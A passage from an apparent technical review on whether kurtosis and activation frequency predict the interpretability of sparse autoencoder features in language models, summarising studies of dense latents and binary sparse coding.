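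Liu and Han divide each activation vector by its norm before running ICA, which removes differences in overall scale but does not fully solve the problem. After normalisation, tokens with massive activations have almost identical vectors, concentrated in the few affected channels. If one of those channels is 45 standard deviations from its usual value at the first of every 1,024 tokens, its excess kurtosis is still about 450. Leaving the first token out of the sample would be a useful further check, though punctuation could still produce outliers.

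### Features that fire on many tokens

Some SAE features fire so often that their kurtosis would be low whatever they stood for. An on/off feature that fires on 10% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, and one that fires on 30% has −1.2. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) investigates features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

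They first asked whether such features are accidents of SAE training. They removed from the model's activations the directions that an SAE's frequent features used, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no frequent features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, frequent features still appeared. This is good evidence that something in the model's activations produces the frequent features, but it does not show that each one has a clear meaning.

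Many frequent features came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, as if each pair represented the positive and negative sides of one signal. The researchers then looked for meanings, using a different test for each kind they suspected.

The clearest cases involve the first letter of the next token. For each feature in a late layer, the researchers listed the 100 tokens it promoted most and the 100 it suppressed most. They found 114 features with a list in which at least 90 tokens began with the same character. Of these, 21 fired on more than 10% of tokens, and they made up a fifth of all the features in that layer that fired that often. A feature for R fired on 16% of tokens, and 98% of its top tokens began with R. A narrower feature for tokens such as "Br" and "Bra" fired on 0.6%. Treated as on/off units, the two have excess kurtoses of 1.4 and 162, although their descriptions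 are equally simple. Their meaning lies in their effect on the output, so a study of only the text that activates them could miss it.

Other frequent features track position. The researchers measured activity along each feature's direction in 5,000 passages and compared it with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text. They counted a feature as tracking position if the rank correlation was above 0.4 in absolute value. This is a fairly loose standard, but the features that met it stood out clearly from the rest. The features for position within a paragraph also did not respond to newlines that the researchers had added only for formatting. If activity along a direction rose steadily from the first token of each text to the last, it would track position perfectly and have an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

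In early layers, whether a token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicted many frequent features fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8. This supports interpreting them as features for a broad category of "meaningful words", although they do not match it exactly.

Another group of features was hard to interpret from the text that activated them. Removing the information along some of their directions changed the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, much more than doing the same for randomly chosen features. Removing others in the group had little effect. For the features with a large effect, the experiment shows what they do more clearly than what concept they stand for.

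The hardest cases for the idea of a monosemantic feature were features whose meaning changed with the text. One pair of opposite features separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from press conferences in another. To test such pairs, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one feature or the other as it continued a text. A language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judgement was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The features may track the current topic, which would be a single role with no fixed topic. The researchers could not rule out that the features represent some general property that is hard to put into words.

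The researchers explained fewer than half of the frequent features. One pair of features in each layer mostly reproduced the direction along which activations vary most, and its meaning was not obvious. They suspect that some of the unexplained features are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Low kurtosis is therefore compatible with a clear role, a changing topic or a mixture.

### Binary features and comparisons at equal frequency

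The features in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* are always fully on or fully off, so their kurtosis depends only on how often they are on. Any relationship between their kurtosis and their interpretability is therefore a relationship between frequency and interpretability.

The researchers hoped that removing weak activations would remove the unrelated meanings that often accompany them. In an ordinary dictionary, for example, one feature fired at high and middle strengths inside the documentation of Python code, but at low strengths on a wide range of other text. The binary features scored higher on average in a small language model, SmolLM2-135M. But the binary dictionary also had more features that fired extremely often, and these tended to score poorly. One fired on more than half of all tokens, and the researchers could find no pattern in its examples. When they weighted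 each feature in proportion to how often it fired, the binary dictionaries often scored below the ordinary ones.

They suggest that training moved the information once carried by weak activations into the very frequent features. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. In a single run with a larger model, the binary features kept their advantage after weighting, although weighting lowered their score on the highlighting test from 0.88 to 0.80. Frequent features therefore scored lower than rare ones, so kurtosis would have tracked the scores in that dictionary through frequency alone.

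The researchers also examined one feature with perfect automated scores. Its description was about the verb "search" and its variants, and it fired on "searching", "looking" and "quest". But it did not fire on other instances of these words in the same passages, including one in a book title. The scores did not reflect this because few of the randomly drawn negative examples mention searching. The feature is less sensitive than its scores imply, though it could still be monosemantic.

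No published study seems to hold activation frequency fixed while comparing kurtosis with interpretability. The frequency weighting for binary features comes close, but it changes how much each feature counts towards an average and does not compare features that fire equally often. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* made comparisons at similar frequencies, but for a feature's share of total activation rather than its kurtosis. A direct test would need features with graded activations, because binary features that fire equally often all have the same kurtosis.
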